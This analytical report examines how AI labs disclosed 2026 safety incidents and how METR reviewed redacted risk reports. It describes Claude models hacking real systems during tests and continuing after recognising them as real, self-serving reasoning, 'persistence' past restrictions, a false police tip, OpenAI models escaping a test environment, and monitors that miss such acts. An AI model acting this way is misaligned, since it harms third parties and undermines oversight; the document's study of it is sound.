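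The 14-day wait has a clear trigger and end, and the training delay has an end date. Scripps News reports that the release pause is meant to let safety measures keep up, but gives no date or test for ending it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as covering one model, while Scripps News refers to new advanced models in general. A reader who saw only the word "pause" could also think that Anthropic had stopped developing AI, when it had set a date to start training the next model.

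## Reporting an incident before the investigation is finished

A lab that discovers an accident involving its AI can publish what it knows within days, or wait until it understands the cause. An early report lets victims protect themselves and prompts other labs to look for the same problem, but its explanation is more likely to be wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published early reports, and both later added worse news.

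### The case for speed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't publish its full technical report until 26 August. Anthropic responded to the first disclosure by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It began on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

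The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything before the search. If OpenAI had withheld everything until its full report, Anthropic might have started looking 36 days later.

Waiting also has advantages. A lab may need to repair a weakness before attackers learn about it, and investigators need time to rerun a model's actions and test what changes them. Anthropic published on 30 July, six days after it found the incidents, and changed its explanation within five weeks.

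A lab can usually establish within days which model did what, when and to whom, but finding out why takes much longer. The lab can publish those facts as soon as it has them and say that it is still investigating the cause.

### What belongs in a first report

Readers of a first report need to know what happened, what the lab doesn't know yet, which explanations are provisional, whom the lab has told, and when it will report again. Anthropic's July report did well at explaining what happened but less well on the other points.

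| Question | What Anthropic reported on 30 July | What readers still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Three incidents in six test runs, with the models involved and the effects | The victims' names |
| What is still unknown? | Whether newer models really behave better, since three cases are too few to tell | A warning that the search could have missed incidents |
| Which explanation is provisional? | The whole post, which "reflects our current understanding" | A warning that the models' written reasoning might not show why they acted |
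| Whom has the lab told? | Its test partner, two of the victims, and the software library that had hosted malicious code; it was still trying to reach the third victim | Whether it had told any government |
| When is the next report? | One transcript within a week | A date for the analysis of the causes |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to name the victims. That decision is easy to defend, because naming the victims would embarrass them and do little to help other readers understand Claude.

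All three incidents happened in exercises that test hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

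Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic argued that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they had read that they were offline.

The July report itself contained evidence against Anthropic's classification. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. In another, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

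The misconfiguration explains how Claude got online, but not why it carried on after signs that the systems were real. A first report could keep these apart:

"We have found at least three cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems during tests. A configuration error had given it internet access. We don't yet know why it carried on after signs that the systems were real, and we may have missed other cases. We have told our test partner and two of the victims, and we are trying to reach the third. We will report again by 31 August, even if we have nothing new."

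Anthropic could have published this as early as it published its actual report. The words "at least" matter because further searching usually adds incidents to a count and rarely removes any.

### Questions from Congress

Twenty-two House Democrats sent Anthropic a letter on 10 August with 17 questions and a request to publish its logs. They gave the company two weeks to answer (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

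Two of the lawmakers' questions turned out to be especially apt. In the first, they asked what evidence Anthropic had, apart from the models' written reasoning, that the models had believed they were in a simulation. They cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. In the second, they asked whether Anthropic believed it had now found every unauthorised action, and on what basis. They also asked about the company's rules for notifying victims and authorities, and what it still didn't know about each incident.

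Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, which covered this letter and a similar one to OpenAI, reported that both companies' agents had "broken out of their environments". That matches OpenAI's account, but Anthropic had reported that its models used a connection somebody had left open. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, also wrote that Anthropic's models had "escaped". These misreadings made the models look more determined to get out than the July report supports, although the report does support serious criticism of what they did once online.

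Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, saying that the company had withheld the logs, had not fully answered most of the questions, and had not revealed how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results. It also claimed that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, but Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He told OpenAI the same day that its answers were also insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

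Anthropic had some reason to withhold the logs. It had explained in July that publishing more transcripts could expose the victims, though it promised a lightly redacted version of one. But it could have offered to show lawmakers the rest in confidence. And protecting victims is no reason to withhold a count of past incidents or a description of who decides when to call the authorities.

### Two alignment issues

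Anthropic changed its explanation between the two letters. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted the evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

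The August post is a better model for a provisional explanation than the July one. It lists questions Anthropic hadn't settled, including how far the models had realized they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It also describes the experiments that might answer them.

The same post covers a case that the original explanation, a wrongly configured environment, couldn't account for. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so readers who thought better configuration would solve the problem had reason to reconsider.

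The first explanation still appears in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor. The entry, dated 1 September, gives misconfigured test environments as the cause.

On 9 September Anthropic published a full alignment assessment and withdrew part of its July account. It wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said", and said it had made them because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

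For the assessment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake, though Anthropic found only weak evidence when it examined the model's internal state to check this.

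The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July report. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack by itself after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic had listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism". In the reruns, that model usually continued attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems.

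Nobody could have run all these experiments in six days, so the July analysis was bound to be incomplete. But Anthropic didn't have to publish a conclusion about the models' beliefs before it had done the work. It deserves credit for identifying the claim it was withdrawing and explaining what was wrong with it. However, the July post still contains the old explanation, and its only listed correction, from 3 August, concerns the name of an evaluation.

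Even after the September assessment, some accounts stayed close to the July version. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is true of how the models got online, but a reader who stopped there would miss the assessment's main finding about what the models did next.

CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reported both forms of misalignment. It also quoted Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who described a model as "fundamentally confused about what is happening". His description fits the model in the fourth incident, which the assessment had added, better than it fits Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real.

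### "Best understood as"

Anthropic also told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes this from the partly retracted letter on Nathan Calvin's list, discussed above.

That letter may be the reply of 24 August or a later one. Casar quoted the August reply several times on 2 September, but not this sentence. If Anthropic wrote the letter in August, it was repeating its July explanation a week before it changed its mind. If it wrote the letter after 9 September, it gave lawmakers an explanation that its own researchers had already publicly rejected.

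Read literally, the sentence is partly defensible. The September assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task they were given, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had made the same point on the first day. But the sentence is a partial statement, whatever its author intended, because it omits the assessment's conclusion that the models' behaviour was misaligned. A lawmaker who read that there was no evidence of "misaligned goals" would probably conclude that there was no misalignment at all.

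When a lab withdraws a statement like this, it should write to the people who received the original, quote the sentence it no longer stands by, and publish both letters with their dates. A remark on social media may reach the company's critics but not the lawmakers.

### How many incidents?

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gone online, a figure that is easy to mistake for the number of times it did. The company used AI agents for the search because there was so much text, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them.

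The fourth incident was in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. CBS News reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit the exercise, but another configuration error kept it from quitting. It then entered a third party's system and read someone's personal information. The operational failure was unusually bad because the model had tried to stop before it entered that system.

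The 31 August post mentioned only the three incidents from July. Either Anthropic hadn't confirmed the fourth by then, or it was holding the news back for the full assessment. Casar had asked whether the three were the only ones, and could reasonably have expected to hear as soon as Anthropic knew there was a fourth.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

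Infosecurity Magazine shortened this to "no additional cases beyond these four", which removes the condition about severity. Readers of that version would have been surprised a month later, when Anthropic disclosed milder cases. The Next Web's headline has the order wrong, because Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began the larger search.

The larger search is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4), and the known ones may be easier to find than the rest. Using Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour also poses a difficulty. Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

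### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face breach also made its earlier account look incomplete. Casar noted that one of OpenAI's teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter. When the breach followed in July, OpenAI had already missed a warning, which is a different problem from having had no warning.

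On 9 September Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Altman in a letter that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". He called it reckless to continue testing after signs of rogue behaviour. According to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), he sent 16 questions and asked for answers and internal records by 1 October. Lawmakers from both parties had now told a lab that its voluntary disclosures were inadequate.

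Both companies' second reports were more damaging than their first. Investigators learn more as they go, and a company under pressure may also choose the mildest explanation that fits the facts so far. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader who treats a first report as a minimum estimate of an incident's severity will be less likely to be surprised by the next one.

OpenAI has since begun to report less serious behaviour too. On 16 September it announced that it would investigate and report misalignment, and it described six cases, including models covering up mistakes and inventing data. It later disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It didn't consider any of these interactions breaches. That may be correct, but a government agency may object to what an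 AI does on its website even if the AI doesn't break into anything.

Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) collects these disclosures under a headline in which AI companies "say" they are investigating tens of thousands of rogue incidents, but the figure came from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. Those sources also said that most of the results weren't public and that none was known to have caused tangible harm. A lab can't sensibly report on each of so many events separately, so it has to decide which ones matter. Readers can judge that decision only if the lab publishes its criteria.

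### A false tip to the police

In its September assessment, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learned about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. On 9 October it released a report on a group of less serious cases. In the best known, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The model had been carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from sending forms.

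Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, the police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable.

That complaint combines two delays. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 days, and better monitoring would have shortened that period. After finding out, it took nine days to tell the police. In July it had contacted its test partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. The company may have wanted to finish checking the other cases first, but it didn't need a complete list to warn a police force about a false lead in a murder case. A lab that reports an incident should give the dates of the event, the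 discovery and the first warning to the victim, so readers can tell the two delays apart.

Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That was true in Philadelphia because the website marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. But Anthropic had no control over the police's spam filter, so a report should explain what could have happened if the tip had got through, as well as the actual impact.

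*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency.

The Insider, a Russian-language news site drawing on a Bloomberg report, adds that Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and that officials processed none of them. Anthropic left some of the agencies unnamed at their request, while the Philadelphia police chose to publish their own case. This arrangement is sensible because victims can judge whether publicity would hurt them.

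### What the law requires

Most of these disclosures were voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law defines such incidents narrowly. They mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic reported no injuries from its four hacking incidents and found no attempt to evade oversight, so the law probably didn't require it to report them. The false tip to the police fits the definition even less.

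The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 gives more precise deadlines for the first report.

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
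| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, the developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule removes most of the conflict between speed and completeness, because nobody expects the first report to contain the final explanation.

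Incident reports are mainly for officials. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries once a year. European law requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. A lab can therefore comply with either law without telling the public anything about a particular incident.

U.S. federal rules may follow. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to CFO Dive. OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules that include incident reporting. On the day Anthropic published its October report, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify victims and deal with incidents involving their models. The Insider calls this an appeal in one sentence and an obligation in another, so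 its legal force is unclear.

Confidential reporting appeals to labs because they can give officials victims' names and unfinished theories without making them public. But OpenAI's public disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records and find breaches that nobody had noticed for months. If OpenAI had told only a government office, Anthropic would have depended on officials to pass on the warning.

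## Letting outside reviewers check what the public cannot see

A lab that can't publish its evidence can show it to an outsider who agrees to keep it secret. The outsider reads the evidence, including passages the lab cut from the public version, then tells the public whether it supports the lab's conclusion and whether the missing passages would change what readers conclude. Readers still have to trust the reviewer instead of the lab, and the reviewer may have seen less than they imagine.

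Suppose a lab rates a risk as low in a report but blacks out one paragraph about security. A reviewer who has read the paragraph could write that it makes no difference, that it is the main reason to agree with the lab, or that it makes the risk look worse than the public text suggests. None of these statements reveals the secret. Reviewers call a redaction "material" if the hidden text affects the conclusion, as in the last two cases.

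METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has produced the longest public series of such reviews. Its *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

### A wrong answer in the first review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the report in which Bowman and colleagues called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 very low. According to METR, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal critique of it, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR then asked for more evidence in writing and in calls.

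Anthropic had cut fairly small passages about its training methods, its filtering of training data, the differences between successive models, and its internal research progress. METR examined what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were true, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the cuts were material. METR thought the cuts struck a reasonable balance.

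The only material cuts concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how it differed from Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what was cut, and Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power and some details about Opus 4.1. Readers know that the estimate exists and that an outsider used it, but not what it was. METR couldn't verify the figure directly.

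METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad motives without mentioning them in its written reasoning. A model can learn this if training rewards it for reasoning that looks innocent. Anthropic at first told METR that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

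The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* says of this, "The system works!" It worked only because METR questioned an answer it could have accepted. Anthropic had misjudged its own training process, apparently without lying, and a reviewer who relies on a lab's answers will repeat such mistakes. METR managed to interview only one employee about the answers, which is too few to rule out lying, although the post suggests the interview should quell that fear.

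An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, so its report improved, but the public saw a milder review than Anthropic had. In 2026 METR started publishing two versions of its review, one based on the report as METR first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR recommends reading the first.

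### Five redactions in March 2026

For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut, a draft of its internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checks the reason Anthropic gave for each cut and makes two small corrections that required reading the passages. Anthropic had attributed four cuts to "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth cut to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason.

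METR considered all five cuts fair, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The missing material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic also told METR things in private that were in neither version of the report, and unlike redactions, these omissions left no visible gap. METR didn't judge whether the report should have included them. Some of this information led METR to drop objections. In one case, Anthropic had written that it distrusted a test because the test hadn't drawn out the model's best performance, but it hadn't given the score. METR objected, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately confirmed that the score was low. Other information made METR more doubtful. When Anthropic admitted to methodological problems in another test, METR became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered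 mistakes elsewhere.

METR's main objection was that the model may behave better when it recognises a test. It also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, and that a survey of 16 employees wasn't a reliable way to detect dangerous new abilities.

### The right conclusion from weak evidence

That survey was central to METR's next review, published in May. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

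METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how weak this was. Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, and four changed their minds or explained that they had been thinking of a different threshold. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A careful reader could have found the five original answers in the public system card, but only someone with access to the private correspondence could discover that the fifth person had not given a direct answer.

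The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed there was a 40 per cent chance, Anthropic could have reported the same result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

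METR also objected that even if AI can't replace researchers completely, it could still speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field.

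Anthropic relied heavily in this section on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey responses, which it only summarised. So although it hadn't asked METR to comment on any redactions there, the public couldn't see everything. Counting redactions is a poor way to measure how much a lab has withheld. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished material.

### How the verdict survives a headline

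METR's May verdict has two halves, and a headline that keeps only one of them will mislead people. The headlines below are invented.

| Headline | What a hurried reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| Outside reviewer agrees AI risk is very low | Anthropic proved its case |
| Outside reviewer finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate | The model may be dangerous |
| AI risk very low, but Anthropic's report doesn't show it, reviewer finds | The model is probably safe, but Anthropic needs a better way to check |

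The first two headlines are true. Anthropic could use the first in an advertisement, and its critics could use the second in a petition. The third is longer but would still fit on a news site.

Real headlines have varied in the same way. FoxxeLabs announced "major safety issues" after the March review. An automated summary of the same review was more accurate. One of Google's Gemini models wrote a page titled *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, which includes both the finding of low risk and the call for more analysis, and leaves out only the exact degree of risk and the model's version number.

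METR could make its verdicts easier to quote in full. It puts both halves of the May verdict in one sentence, but the sentence is nearly 50 words long, so people who quote it will be tempted to cut it. A shorter version, such as "The risk is very low, but this report doesn't establish that", would have been harder to split.

METR's terminology can also mislead people. In the updated May review, METR rates the "adequacy of information" behind Anthropic's main conclusion as sufficient, but says in its summary that the evidence is "inadequate to establish" that conclusion. The rating means only that Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. Someone who quoted the rating without its definition could make METR sound satisfied.

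The half about evidence matters more for future models. Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect whatever the survey showed. But employees could have given the same reassuring answers about a later, more capable model, when the outside evidence might not have been reassuring.

### When most of the evidence is missing

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 risk report. The 20 October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. In a heading, thezvi summarised it as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low, much the same verdict as in May.

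The other appeared on 5 November and returned to automated research. METR compared the public report with the private version and other unpublished data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This kind of review is useful because it tells the public how the hidden evidence differs from the published account without revealing that evidence.

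On the same day, METR released a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few relevant items that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

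METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's corresponding estimate was higher, at 1.9, mainly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

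METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR kept the right to disclose what access it had been given, whether Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Its findings did depend on that material.

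In a statement translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR says that it could publish its overall conclusions freely and that it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given the stakes.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

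This is a serious argument, because the details that would convince a sceptic are probably the ones a rival would copy. Anthropic also showed the evidence to someone who could keep it secret, and a lab that was only hiding something embarrassing might have refused to do that. But the cuts protect Anthropic's commercial lead as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular cut serves.

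The missing evidence also matters for Anthropic's obligations, because some of its commitments to delay depend on whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already, judging from METR's report and Anthropic's policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Until a lab publishes such an analysis, the public can't fully check whether its commitments apply.

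When this much is withheld, readers guess at what it contains. METR said that the unpublished evidence had informed it most, but also that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its researchers also disagreed somewhat with one another. thezvi inferred that the unpublished case was stronger than the published one, which may be right, but METR did not claim this.

News stories left much of this uncertainty out of their openings. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* has a section headed "Report was peppered with caveats", but its headline and opening sentence include no caveats. Readers who stopped there wouldn't have learned that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than ordinary work.

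### Reviewing several labs, and one accident

METR has also tried reviewing several labs at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would start operating without authorisation. METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, read unpublished evidence, and wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

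METR said in a redaction statement near the top of the public report that no company had withheld information important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers can learn from one such sentence how much the secrecy matters before they read the rest. The statement should be just as short when the redactions do matter.

METR had followed a similar practice in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which included a note on independence. Sato, commenting for METR's team, listed what they cut: details of a questionnaire that OpenAI answered, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. Such a list is more helpful than a bare assurance because readers can judge for themselves whether the omissions sound important.

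Reviewers have much less time after an accident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

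METR's *Featured Research* calls this a "brief independent investigation" and labels it a partnership. Both descriptions fit, since METR reached its own conclusions but could examine only what OpenAI made available. A headline calling the investigation "independent" would not convey that limit.

### Employee-like access

Most outside testers send questions to a model over the internet and never see how a lab uses it. In an embedded assessment, reviewers work inside the lab with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In October METR reported that it had worked with Redwood on a similar three-week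 exercise at OpenAI.

Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded reviewers continuously, and Altman has similarly committed to employee-like access. The November study of Anthropic's research was separate from this plan, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

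Labs worry that resident reviewers will come across trade secrets or find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising reviewers, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some of these precautions are risky, because a supervisor can also keep a reviewer away from bad news. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give reviewers any information they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, and the lab would have to tell them that reason.

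They distinguish four levels of publication. The last column below adds what each level would leave uncertain.

| What the public gets | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|
| No information | Whether a review took place |
| A statement that a review took place | What the reviewers found |
| A summary | How good the evidence was |
| A detailed report | Whatever the lab redacted |

Saying only that a review took place could be worse than saying nothing. "Independent experts have examined our safeguards" sounds like approval, but a lab could truthfully write it even if the experts had condemned the safeguards.

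Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering the scope of the work, the evidence, its limits, and any recommendations the lab hasn't yet followed. The lab would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The reviewers would keep editorial control, so the lab couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. They would also say whether any redactions were material.

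METR's November study shows why the level of publication isn't enough. The report was detailed but left out most of the best evidence. A one-page summary with nothing important removed might have been easier to judge. METR disclosed that the cuts were material, as the proposal requires, but Anthropic had a broader right to redact than the proposal would allow.

Reviewers who find something serious also need someone to tell. Charnock and colleagues want the lab to name a senior employee who must respond, and they want reviewers to take unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. For particularly serious problems that nobody inside will fix, they propose that reviewers go to the government. A reviewer who could only publish would have to choose between breaking a confidentiality agreement and writing a vague warning.

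### What the law lets companies withhold

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both allow companies to keep safety information from the public, but in different ways.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
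| What it can leave out | Whatever it must cut to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Anything that would weaken its safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
| What it has to disclose about the cuts | Their character and the reason for them, as far as secrecy permits | Nothing specific |
| Who holds the full text | The company, which must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office also receives it, apart from anything national security law forbids |

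Neither list includes embarrassment as a reason for withholding information, though "trade secrets" and "sensitive commercial information" are broad enough to cover some embarrassing material. In California the public can see that a passage is missing and read the reason given, but the law doesn't require an outsider to check that the reason is true. METR's complaint about a wrong label in March shows that such a check can find mistakes.

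The public may see less in Europe, because a summary does not show where information was left out, but officials see much more. European readers therefore rely on the AI Office to notice a misleading omission, while Californians have to hope that a court or the attorney general will eventually ask for the original.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, this ban could cover a redacted report if the missing passages would reverse its message.

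Some laws provide for outside review. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much third parties were involved in assessing a model, but doesn't require them to involve any. The European code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, so a company could pass the audit and still be wrong about how dangerous its model is.

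### Publishing a hash now and the text later

A lab can also use a cryptographic hash to prove that it wrote something by a certain date without revealing what it wrote. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. One common method, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text.

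Suppose a lab finds a weakness in a widely used web browser. It writes a description of the weakness but publishes only the description's hash. Three months later, after the browser's makers have fixed the problem, it publishes the description. Anyone can then calculate the description's hash and check that it matches the one published earlier. To cheat, the lab would have needed two different texts with the same hash, and finding such a pair should take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 3 × 10^38.

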